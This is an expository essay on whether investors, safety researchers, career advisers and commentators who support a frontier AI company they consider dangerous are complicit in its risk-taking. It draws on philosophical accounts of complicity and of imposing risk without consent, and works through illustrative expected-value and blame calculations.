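# Complicity and moral responsibility in supporting a risky frontier AI developer

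## Who supports a risky AI developer, and why the question arises

Some people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe still support a company that builds it, usually because they think the company is more careful than its rivals. Catastrophe here means human extinction, the permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. A supporter is anyone who gives such a company money, works for it, encourages others to work for it, or speaks well of it. The question is what these supporters are responsible for if they are right about the danger.

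Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In the familiar examples, the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, like the driver of a getaway car, or does not much care what happens. The supporter of a risky AI developer is unusual because she has often worried about the danger for years and gives that worry as her reason for helping. An investor who dismisses talk of extinction as science fiction may be careless or mistaken, but he believes he is investing in an ordinary software company. A supporter who accepts the warnings cannot later claim that she was unaware of the danger.

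### The companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in its last substantial revision, in August 2024.

People who support the most careful developer start from the premise that others will build the technology anyway. They argue that a careful company at the front can study the dangers in the strongest systems, set standards that competitors copy, and warn governments with an authority that outsiders lack. They conclude that it is better for people who fear the technology to be among those leading its development.

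Some evidence supports the point about standards. In 2023 Anthropic published a scaling policy, a set of rules on which safeguards it must have before building or releasing more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. But a company can do most of these things only if it stays at or near the front, which means it must keep building stronger models and finding the money to pay for them. Each careful company therefore adds to the competition, which may leave everyone less time to make the technology safe.

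Most of the present argument is about Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some former employees also mentioned personal conflict. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and came to rank AI among the most serious and neglected risks.

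Early funding came from similar sources. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long warned about AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (Anthropic, 2021).

On 19 November 2026 the company listed on the stock market. It raised about $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, and ended its first day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In its prospectus, the company gave investors an unusual warning, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers did not build and deploy them responsibly. By then, Nolan reports, some prominent people in AI safety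 had openly broken with the company, which they had once considered an ally.

All of this predates Anthropic. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and, according to Fortune (2020), as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Its early backers included Elon Musk, who also feared what superintelligent machines might do. Fortune listed Tallinn as a backer too, but Semafor interviewed him and reported in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that he had offered to fund OpenAI's safety research and ultimately gave the organisation no money. He was, however, an early funder and board member of DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014.

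People worried about AI have now backed three leading developers in turn. OpenAI's first supporters hoped it would balance DeepMind and Google, and Anthropic's hoped it would do better than OpenAI. This history means that the ethical problem would remain even if Anthropic disappeared, because someone would presumably make the same argument for the next careful company. The history does not prove that backing Anthropic was a mistake, since Anthropic may be better than the first two.

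### Four supporters

Four typical roles cover most cases of support for a risky AI developer: early investor, safety researcher on the staff, career adviser and commentator. Some people have more than one of these roles.

An investor supplies capital and, at an early stage, a vote of confidence that may attract other people. Tallinn is the obvious example. He told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", reasoning that a company will raise money from somebody and that it is better for the money to come from people who will press for caution. He was ambivalent about Anthropic from the start, because a new company focused on safety was also a new entrant in the race. By the time of the interview he had concluded that the plan of steering the industry through investment had failed. Three years later, on the podcast Manifold, he remarked that each individual stakeholder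 had less and less voice as Anthropic grew. An early investor can thus lose influence over a company he helped to start, while the company continues to operate.

The safety researcher contributes labour. She may work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. She may also test new models for dangerous abilities. Her defence is that this work lowers the risk whatever the rest of the company does. This is a serious defence, but the work seldom only reduces risk, because a model that does what people want is also a better product. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. This method helps developers control their models, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field. The organisation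 guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though it concedes that experts disagree sharply about which research does.

The adviser supplies a developer with people rather than building anything herself. 80,000 Hours is again the best-known case, and its recommendation on working at a frontier company is "it's complicated". It favours certain posts in safety research, information security and policy. It judges that the great majority of jobs, including sales, fundraising and engineering stronger models, mainly speed up the company, and it tells readers to avoid them unless they have great confidence in the leadership. It also tells them to be ready to leave. The advice keeps changing, and in October 2026 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode titled *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*. Unlike other supporters, the adviser contributes only through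 the free decisions of adults who could have ignored her. But one persuasive page may bring in more talent than any single researcher could supply by taking a job.

Finally, commentators support the company by writing essays or giving interviews that present it as the responsible one. They may own no shares and draw no salary, but they improve its reputation, which helps it recruit staff and win the trust of officials. Their praise is nearly always comparative, and readers can easily mistake it for an endorsement of the work itself. Tallinn, who has been both an investor and a commentator, separated the two when he spoke to Semafor. He said that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but that he was still not sure that it, or anyone, should be doing this work.

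### Some ethical vocabulary

Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. Deontologists think people also have duties, such as not killing and keeping their word, that they may not set aside merely to bring about somewhat better results. Most people's everyday morality mixes the two, and much of the disagreement about AI developers comes from people drawing on different parts of that mixture.

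Nobody knows the results in advance, so a consequentialist has to work with expected value. To find the expected value of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, given that act, and adds up the products:

EV(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

The figure means little unless it is compared with what would have happened if the person had acted otherwise.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that without a careful company a careless rival will certainly be the first to build dangerously powerful systems, and that the chance of catastrophe is then 20 percent. Suppose that if the careful company exists it gets there first half the time, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is only 10 percent. The other half of the time the rival still wins, but the extra competition has made it hurry, so its chance of causing a catastrophe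 rises to 24 percent. The overall risk with the careful company in the race is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 24% = 17%

which is three points better than 20. If catastrophe is the only outcome at stake, the company is worth having. But if competition pushes the hurried rival's figure to 32 percent instead, the total comes to 21 percent and the company has made matters worse. The break-even point is 30. Nobody can measure that quantity with any confidence, and yet the sign of the whole answer hangs on it.

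Even in the favourable version, five of the 17 percentage points of risk come from catastrophes that the careful company itself would cause. For a consequentialist, a larger reduction in risk elsewhere outweighs those five points. A deontologist may well ask whether anyone is entitled to help one party expose everyone else to a 5 percent chance of disaster, even if this lowers the total risk.

An act is a pro tanto wrong if there is a real moral reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing overall, but the promise still mattered, and she owes the friend an explanation. Similarly, a supporter might hold that helping a dangerous company is wrong in this limited sense but justified overall, which is different from holding that it needs no justification.

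Whether an act is wrong is also a different question from whether the person who did it is to blame. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy and the patient dies, she is not to blame, though philosophers disagree about whether her act was wrong but excusable, or right given her evidence. Conversely, a man who gives his uncle a cure, believing it to be poison, does no harm but deserves a lot of blame. Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have found out and what they were trying to do.

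### Three questions

These distinctions separate three questions that disputes about supporters tend to confuse: whether the company does more good than harm, whether supporting it is permissible, and whether the supporter is to blame if things go badly.

Much of the public argument concerns only the company, and often only part of that question. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Even if they are right, the world would not necessarily be safer without it. If the careful company in the example above instead wins the race 80 percent of the time, and the rival's hurried figure stays at 24 percent, the careful company accounts for 8 points of risk and the rival for 4.8. The careful company is then more likely to cause a catastrophe, but the total risk still drops from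 20 percent to 12.8. Adler's remark is alarming and may be true, but someone could accept it and still defend Anthropic. The defender cannot treat the company's good intentions as an answer, however, because the total risk depends on how the company's presence affects everyone's behaviour, including its rivals'.

A verdict on the company also doesn't settle what an individual may do. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, but that working in such a company's communications department is not. If so, someone who thinks a company is harmful on the whole could properly take one job there and refuse another. Someone could also coherently expect a company to do more good than harm and still think it wrong to help, because she believes that no private firm may risk the lives of people who never agreed to it, or because the only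 help she could give would involve misleading recruits about the risks.

How much blame supporters deserve depends partly on what they could have known when they gave their support. The people who funded Anthropic in 2021 were judging a small research company by its founders' records and stated plans. Those who bought shares in November 2026 could read about existential risk in the prospectus. If the company caused a disaster, the two groups would not be equally to blame for having backed it. Nor would a disaster show that supporters had chosen badly, because even if they were right to accept a 17 percent risk instead of a 20 percent one, disaster would still follow about one time in six. A commentator who called the company safe without looking into it was reckless with other people's trust, whether or not a disaster happens.

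Human extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry, so supporters who want to know what they would be responsible for have to work it out beforehand, while they can still change what they are doing.

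## What makes someone complicit in another's wrong

Most supporters never decide to train or release a dangerous AI model. The developer does, so it is the principal, the agent who commits the main wrong to which others contribute. Assuming the developer acts wrongly, a supporter shares responsibility only if something connects her to the wrong, and philosophers disagree about what that connection must be. Some say it is an intention to take part, and others say it is a causal effect on what the principal does. Still others think it is enough that she knew she might be helping.

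### Taking part

In February 1945 hundreds of Allied bombers set fire to Dresden and killed tens of thousands of people. So many planes flew that any one airman's absence would probably have changed little or nothing. Christopher Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter from his 2000 book, argues that each airman is still accountable for the bombing because he intentionally took part in what the crews did together.

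The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes the general principle that a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in their wrong, regardless of how much difference she makes herself. She need only intend her action as part of what the group is doing, even if she doesn't want the harm. The post suggests that an airman owes regret, memory and self-scrutiny, which nobody would ask of a man who spent the war at home in Iowa.

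This view is attractive because some wrongs seem to belong to groups. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, gives the example of genocide, which seems to be a different wrong from the murders that make it up. No single killer commits the whole genocide, so it is hard to say how anyone can be to blame for it. Lawson turns to Kutz's principle for an answer.

Among supporters of an AI developer, the principle applies most strongly to employees. A safety researcher joins an organisation whose members are building the most capable models they can, and she does the part they give her. If the company releases a dangerous model, she is not excused by the fact that her work changed neither its abilities nor its release date. Her dislike of the race is also a weak excuse, just as pacifism is for someone who designs weapons. She might reply that the project she joined was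 making AI safe, and that other people are responsible for the company's products. This reply is stronger if she publishes methods that any developer can use than if she prepares each model for sale.

Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, objects that the principle spreads accountability too widely. She imagines Manu, who overhears his workmates planning a game of rugby in the park and clears some picnickers out of the way. Suppose he shouts, kicks their plates and spits in the salad. On her reading of Kutz, his workmates are accountable for this because he did it to help with their game, though they never asked him to do anything. Likewise, a researcher at a large AI company would have to answer for a lobbyist's lie to a senator if the lie served the company's plans. But Lawford-Smith concedes that one could repair the principle by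 tying each individual to the joint project and not to every other member's conduct, so that the researcher would answer for the models but not for the lie.

A more damaging problem concerns people outside the group. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, point out that one can contribute to a project without participating in it. Someone who gives a Boy Scout money for his troop's project has not joined the troop, and a neutral country can lend ships to a country at war without entering the war. Similarly, Kutz's principle may not cover an investor who hands over money and takes no interest in how the company spends it, even though she has paid for the computers.

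### Helping through another person

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that people are implicated in a wrong only if they affect it. He holds that principals and accomplices both make a causal difference, but accomplices make theirs through principals. When a man pays a hitman to kill an enemy, the payment causes the killing and therefore the death, but the hitman is still the only killer. We are directly responsible for our own actions, and responsible for other people's only so far as we contributed to them.

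Some wrongs do not divide up in this way. Gardner notes that if the wrong is simply acting with fatal consequences, anyone who gets another person to commit it has committed it too. Whether an investor is an accomplice therefore depends on how we describe the developer's wrong. If the wrong is releasing a dangerous model, only the developer can commit it, and an investor is at most an accomplice. If the wrong is raising the chance of a catastrophe, an investor whose money raises that chance commits it herself, and calling her complicit would understate her role.

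Help that the principal did not need is a difficult case for a causal account of complicity. Suppose a woman lends tools to a burglar who would have got into the house without them. Gardner holds that she still contributed, provided that the tools actually helped. Her help replaced a burglary she would have had no part in with a similar one that she assisted. She may not simply cancel one against the other, because she is involved only in the one she assisted. She can cite the burglary she displaced as a justification, but only if avoiding it was among her reasons for lending the tools. An investor like Tallinn, who hoped to displace money from less careful investors, can at least attempt this defence, unlike someone who invested for profit and thought of the argument afterwards.

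Gardner thinks that help which has no effect on the principal is only a failed attempt at complicity. Courts have not always agreed. *Legal versus Moral Complicity* (Mellema 2011) describes a New Zealander named Larkin who overheard two men planning to rob a liquor store and decided, without telling them, to act as their lookout. When he arrived, the robbery was over and the police were there. He ran, they caught him, and the court found him complicit. Mellema sides with the court because Larkin meant to help. Gardner's description seems better, because although Larkin did something wrong, he had no effect on what the robbers did. By the same reasoning, a commentator who praises a developer in an essay that nobody reads has not contributed to anything the developer does.

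A helper can be complicit even if the principal doesn't know about the help. Mellema also cites the case of Tally, who persuaded a telegraph operator not to send a warning to the intended victim of a murder. The court held Tally complicit, although the killers knew nothing about what he had done. Gardner can agree, because Tally's help worked. Likewise, a supporter can be complicit in a company's wrong even if the company has never heard of her.

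### Knowing that one might help

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin had humanitarian workers chiefly in mind, including those who ran aid in refugee camps controlled by killers. Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity:

- The person makes a contribution that is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- She knows, or should have known, that she is contributing.
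- She knows, or should have known, that the other party is acting wrongly.

An accomplice does not have to share the wrongful aim. Catholic moral theologians call it formal cooperation when she does and material cooperation when she does not. Lepora and Goodin give the example of someone who signs a cheque, foreseeing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people with them. The only intention she needs in order to be complicit is the intention to sign the cheque. An investor who funds a company she considers dangerous is in much the same position, even if she would like the money to be spent on safety research.

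The contribution need only be potentially causal. Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what its agent could reasonably have expected at the time. They hold that a back-up assassin contributes even if the first assassin's shot proves fatal, because the first gun might have jammed. Gardner disagrees. In his example, a burglar's friend who supplies tools can't know whether she is complicit until she learns whether the tools were any use. Lepora and Goodin's test suits supporters of an AI developer better, because they can apply it before giving their support.

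Lepora and Goodin use "complicity" in a sense that excludes joint wrongdoing. Joint wrongdoers are co-principals, whose actions together make up the wrong. Lepora and Goodin suggest that the crews who bombed Dresden were co-principals, because their combined actions were the firebombing. The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives an example closer to AI, in which a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others do with it, but consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime are co-principals. At a frontier developer, the engineers who train the most powerful model look like co-principals. A safety researcher contributes if she publishes a method that the company later adopts, but she arguably does part of the wrong herself if she prepares a dangerous model for release.

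Complicity also excludes involvement that has no causal effect. *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, Lepora and Goodin's summary of their book, gives the example of pardoning a wrong that is entirely over. Looking the other way, keeping company with wrongdoers or merely staying close to them may be blameworthy, but these acts count as complicity only if they could help or encourage a wrong. For example, criminals may commit another crime because they know a witness will stay silent.

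In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) likewise requires a contributing action, and he distinguishes enabling, facilitating and condoning. Roughly, enabling a harm means supplying what the wrongdoer needs, and facilitating it means making it easier or more likely. In examples discussed in a review of the book, a dealer who sells an assassin his rifle enables the killing, and a friend who tells him where to stand facilitates it. A developer's early funders tend to enable any harm it does, while people who improve its recruitment or reputation usually only facilitate it.

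It is harder to say whether condoning a wrong makes someone complicit in it. In his earlier paper Mellema draws on Thomas Aquinas, who listed nine routes to complicity, among them counsel, flattery, silence and failing to denounce. Mellema imagines a woman who bakes her brother a cake and praises him for a murder he has already committed. He thinks she is complicit and a little blameworthy even if her praise encourages no further crime. The review objects that nobody can contribute to a murder after it has happened, only to some later wrong, such as the murderer's escape from justice. The objection is sound, but it does little to excuse people who praise AI companies. A developer releases one model after another, so praise for the last one may help it hire staff and raise money for the next.

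Mellema holds that complicity is always blameworthy. The review objects that this sets aside some of the most interesting cases, such as undercover police officers who assist a crime in order to prevent worse ones. For Lepora and Goodin, to be complicit is only to have "a case to answer", and the answer may be perfectly good. Gardner finds the matter tricky and would consider at least some justifications before calling anyone an accomplice. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how a supporter can defend herself. If complicity is always blameworthy, a supporter who believes she is justified has to deny that she is complicit, and the argument becomes one about whether the word applies. In Lepora and Goodin's sense, she can admit that she is complicit and explain why she gave her support.

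### Grading the contribution

Complicity in this sense comes in degrees. Lawford-Smith reports that Lepora and Goodin propose scoring each contribution from 0 to 100, as a weighted average of six factors.

Centrality measures how much the wrong depends on the contribution. Lepora and Goodin list the possible ways in which the wrong could come about, weight each by its probability, and ask in what share of them the contribution is necessary:

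centrality = P(ways that need the contribution) / P(all ways)

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company builds a dangerous model and would have collapsed without one early investor, and a 60 percent chance that it builds one and would have found the money elsewhere. The investor's centrality is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25.

Proximity depends on how many choices and accidents lie between the contribution and the wrong. A person who funds a start-up is many decisions away from any dangerous release, while an engineer who prepares the release is very close. Reversibility is whether the contributor can undo the contribution. A researcher can resign but cannot unpublish a method, and an investor who sells her shares to someone else does not take back the money the company has spent. Frequency distinguishes a single gift from a monthly one. The remaining factors are whether the contributor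 helped to make the plan or merely follows it, and whether she and the principal adjust to each other's actions. Lepora and Goodin contrast two complicit scientists, one who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it for pay.

Averaging these factors can give odd results. Lawford-Smith thinks people who buy sweatshop clothes would probably score high on contribution, because they buy often, can seldom undo the effect, and sometimes trigger a new order directly. Yet she also says a single purchase is hardly ever central and shoppers play no part in the planning. If the six factors had equal weight, full marks on three and none on the rest would give 50 out of 100. A contribution that almost nothing depends on should not score that high merely because it is frequent and hard to undo, so it would be safer to let centrality cap the total.

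### The blame formula

Lepora and Goodin describe blame for complicity as a function of four things: how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the principal's purpose. That general statement leaves open how the four combine. The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the combination as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

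where responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and on what she knew or should have known.

Most of this fits Lepora and Goodin's explanation of the factors. A person with no responsibility gets no blame. A person can be blameworthy without sharing the wrongful purpose, but sharing it makes her more so. The formula also uses the badness of the wrong, not the guilt of the wrongdoer, as they insist it should. In their example, Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Similarly, a supporter cannot reduce her own blame by pointing out that a developer's founders are sincere or that competition forced them to act as they did.

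The part after the plus sign is a problem because it doesn't depend on badness or contribution. Sharing a petty thief's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. It adds the same amount even for someone who contributes nothing, although that person is not complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense.

Some made-up scores show how much this matters. An early investor has a responsibility of 0.9 for supporting a wrong of badness 1, contributes 0.3 to it and does not share the developer's purpose. A commentator has the same responsibility for supporting the same wrong and contributes only 0.05, but shares the purpose to a degree of 0.5.

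Investor: (0.9 × 1 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.27

Commentator: (0.9 × 1 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.495

The commentator is rated nearly twice as blameworthy as the investor, though she contributes a sixth as much. This is hard to believe. About nine-tenths of her score comes from her attitude, which would have been the same if she had written nothing.

The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The essay lets shared purpose rise to an unspecified maximum, so the range from 0 to 1 is an assumption. With a maximum of 0.1, the commentator's half share would be worth 0.05, her total would fall to 0.09, and the investor would be three times as blameworthy. A better formula might let shared purpose multiply what a person contributes:

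blame = responsibility × badness × contribution × (1 + shared purpose)

The investor still scores 0.27, and the commentator drops to about 0.07. This version fits Lepora and Goodin's view that the badness of helping with a wrong derives from the badness of the wrong itself. The abstract of their book calls the formula a "decision heuristic", and it works better as a list of questions than as a way to rank people.

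The meaning of shared purpose is also unclear when nobody intends the catastrophe. If the purpose is the catastrophe, neither the commentator nor anyone at the company shares it. Every supporter then scores zero on that factor, and under the original formula the investor's total is 0.27 and the commentator's is 0.045. If the purpose is to build the most capable AI before anyone else does, a commentator who hopes her favourite company will win shares it, but so do most investors. An investor could score zero on shared purpose only if, like Tallinn, he invested mainly to make the company more cautious.

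It seems more sensible to ask whether the supporter shares the developer's willingness to impose the danger on everyone. A commentator who praises the most careful company while calling for a treaty to stop the race shares little of that willingness, while one who writes that the gamble is worth taking shares a good deal. Lawford-Smith reports that Lepora and Goodin treat disapproval of wrongdoing as the moral default, so it earns a reluctant contributor no credit. She avoids the extra blame but remains responsible for her contribution.

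### Scattered supporters

Kutz's account gives different results from Lepora and Goodin's when many people contribute to a wrong without any organisation. Lawford-Smith tests both on shoppers who buy goods made by exploited workers. On Kutz's account, a shopper has no joint wrong to participate in, because shoppers have no common plan and it is the companies that mistreat the workers. Even if consumers collectively fail to resist the injustice, hardly anyone buys a T-shirt in order to contribute to that failure. Lepora and Goodin do not require that intention. On their account, a shopper is complicit if she knows, or should know, that her purchases may lead a company to order more of the same goods, even though any single purchase will probably change nothing.

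Small shareholders in a listed AI company resemble these shoppers, and Lepora and Goodin's account fits them better for the same reason. An early supporter such as a start-up's lead investor, by contrast, is more like the few influential customers of small luxury firms, for whom Lawford-Smith makes an exception and who may have a say in what the firm does. Employees share a plan in the ordinary sense, so Kutz's principle fits them well.

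Lepora and Goodin's account has its own critics. Lawford-Smith thinks its many categories and factors make it hard to apply, and notes that it does not tell complicit people what they must now do. Hugo Slim, reviewing *On Complicity and Compromise*, calls the framework useful but "a bit clunky", and expects some readers to find it too liberal or too consequentialist. Philippe Calain, in his *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise'*, agrees with leaving shared purpose out of the definition but thinks this may be controversial.

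A more serious worry is that the definition covers almost everybody. A customer who pays for a chatbot and a lecturer who teaches future engineers may both know that they could be helping a dangerous company. Lepora and Goodin can reply that such people contribute very little and need only a modest justification. This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the grading, the least convincing part of their account. Their definition is still the best starting point for a supporter, because she can use it before she acts to work out whether she has something to justify. Kutz's principle is also useful for insiders who take part in a wrong but cannot identify any difference they made.

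The table applies the accounts to the four typical supporters, assuming that the developer acts wrongly and that the supporter knows about the danger.

| Supporter | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin | Mellema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early investor | Complicit if she joins in the company's project; perhaps not if she only supplies money | Complicit if the money helped the company to do the wrong | Complicit, with a fairly large contribution | Enables the wrong |
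| Safety researcher on the staff | Complicit as a participant, even if her work changed nothing | Complicit only if her work helped the company to do the wrong | Complicit if her work could help; a co-principal if she carries out part of the wrong | Facilitates the wrong if her work makes it easier |
| Career adviser | Usually not complicit, since she stands outside the project | Complicit if her recruits helped the company to do the wrong | Complicit, but at a distance, because recruits make their own choices | Facilitates the wrong indirectly, through the recruits |
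| Commentator | Not complicit unless she writes as part of the company's effort | Complicit only if the praise had some effect on what the company did | Complicit if the praise could help; otherwise she merely condones | Condones the wrong, and may be complicit even if the praise has no effect |

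## Whether building dangerous AI is a wrong one can be complicit in

Nobody can be complicit in a wrong that nobody commits. If a developer builds dangerous models for years and no catastrophe follows, its critics have to explain what it did to anyone. They usually answer that it risked other people's lives. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The developer imposes a serious risk of death on everyone.
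2. The people at risk have not consented.
3. The benefits do not justify the risk.
4. Imposing a serious risk of death on people without their consent, and without benefits that justify it, wrongs them even if nobody dies.

If all four claims are true, the developer is already doing wrong and its supporters may already be complicit.

Supporters who fear a catastrophe accept the first claim, and so do the heads of some developers. The mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that Dario Amodei put the danger at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. That figure covers AI as a whole, so one company's share is smaller, but even a tenth of it would be at least 1 percent. Nobody would accept that risk from an airline. The other claims need more argument.

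### Whether risk alone wrongs anyone

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that a bystander could have used force to stop the man, that the state could properly punish him, and that no amount of enjoyment would justify what he did. Smith takes these as signs that the man infringed his neighbour's rights. Judith Thomson called a risk like this, that never turns into harm, a pure risk.

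It is harder to say what the neighbour lost. In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, Rowe argues that a risk of harm is not itself a harm. John Oberdiek, in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), thinks that imposing a risk on someone reduces her autonomy. He compares it to laying traps where she might walk, which leaves her fewer safe options even if she never steps on one. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that risk limits people's options only metaphorically. The objection seems right about the sleeping neighbour, who could do everything the next morning that he could have done without the risk.

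A better explanation is that whoever imposes the risk decides for the people exposed to it. The philosopher Rahul Kumar says that a drunk driver takes other people's lives in his hands. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) builds on this idea with an account of domination, which means being subject to power that one cannot control. It discusses residents of Chandler, Arizona, who threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a couple's ten-year-old son, and the couple complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in the test. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, the company wronged the residents whether or not it injured anyone, because it could expose them to danger as it pleased, without penalty, and they had no say.

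This fits frontier AI well, because nobody can move away from it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, adds that other dangerous industries have mandatory standards and liability, while comparable rules for AI are new or missing, so the people at risk have little recourse. If the wrong is domination, enforceable laws would reduce it even if the danger stayed the same. A scaling policy does much less, because the company that wrote it can change it. But domination cannot be the whole explanation. A government that won an election on a promise to play Russian roulette with its citizens would still wrong the people who voted against it. The size of the danger and what people get in return also matter.

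### Consent and fair shares

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge opening and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but he at least asks his passengers, while AI companies have not asked the other eight billion people.

However, requiring them to get everyone's agreement would go too far. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that if each person could veto every risk to herself, one resident could stop all the driving in her town, and her neighbours could stop her from heating her house with coal. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, likewise wants people who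 take risks on behalf of the whole world to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can, but no frontier developer has such a mandate.

A defender might reply that people would consent if they thought about it clearly. Hansson doubts that such hypothetical consent can settle much, because reasonable people follow different rules for dealing with risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, has said that a chance of extinction below 2 percent, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", would not justify halting AI development. A dying patient who hopes for a cure might accept 10 percent, and a healthy woman with young children might refuse a tenth of 1 percent. Neither is irrational, so they could settle on a level of risk that both accept only if the more cautious of them decided for everybody.

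Any such limit has to cover the whole programme, because a developer that allowed itself a 2 percent risk with each new model would soon use up everyone's luck. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The chance of surviving 35 of them is

0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

Hansson proposes a test for acceptable risk that doesn't depend on consent. He starts from a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. A larger benefit to someone else is not enough, since that would let a factory poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained more than the neighbours lost. But requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would rule out traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass her. Hansson therefore suggests that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking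 that benefits each person in it.

Frontier AI might pass this test one day. A subsistence farmer faces the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, but the shareholder may become rich, while the farmer may get a better malaria vaccine. The risk could be worth it for her, but nobody has ensured that it will be, and the benefits are hardly divided equitably. For now, the ordinary benefits of AI do not seem to justify the risk. The remaining argument is that a careful company prevents a greater risk.

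### Revolvers and toasters

The right that Hansson starts from may seem absurdly broad. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, so anyone who makes toast would seem to infringe their neighbours' rights.

Smith shows that ignoring risks below some threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the man with the sleeping neighbour chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. The chance of a death is 1 in 600,000, but it would still be outrageous to pull the trigger. Smith thinks this differs from making toast because a death from the revolver would need no special explanation, since the bullet had to be somewhere. A death caused by a neighbour making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. He proposes that people have a right against risks in which harm would be a normal outcome in this sense, however improbable.

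By this test, AI looks more like the revolver, at least to someone who accepts the warnings. If nobody knows how to ensure that a very capable model has the aims its makers intend, a model with the wrong aims is one of the normal results of building it. A supporter who thinks researchers have nearly solved this problem can compare a catastrophe to a kitchen fire, but then she no longer thinks the company is especially dangerous. The risk of extinction also doesn't become small because many people share it, since a 5 percent chance that everyone dies is a 5 percent chance of death for each person.

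### The paralysis argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) extend the worry about ordinary life. They argue that anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that harming counts for more than helping, should do almost nothing.

A woman who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A tiny change in timing means a different child is born. Over the centuries, that child and her descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. She has no reason to expect her drive to cause more deaths than it prevents, but if harming counts for more than helping, the two do not cancel out. If she sits still at home, she merely allows whatever happens.

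MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling enchanted dice that will either save a life or kill someone and will pay the roller a dollar. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, and the reason against killing is twice as strong as the reason to save. Leaving out the dollar, the roll scores

(0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 2) = −0.5

so she should leave the dice alone, and by the same reasoning she should not drive to the supermarket. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it to challenge the usual distinctions between harming, helping and allowing. The most promising escape, they think, is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction.

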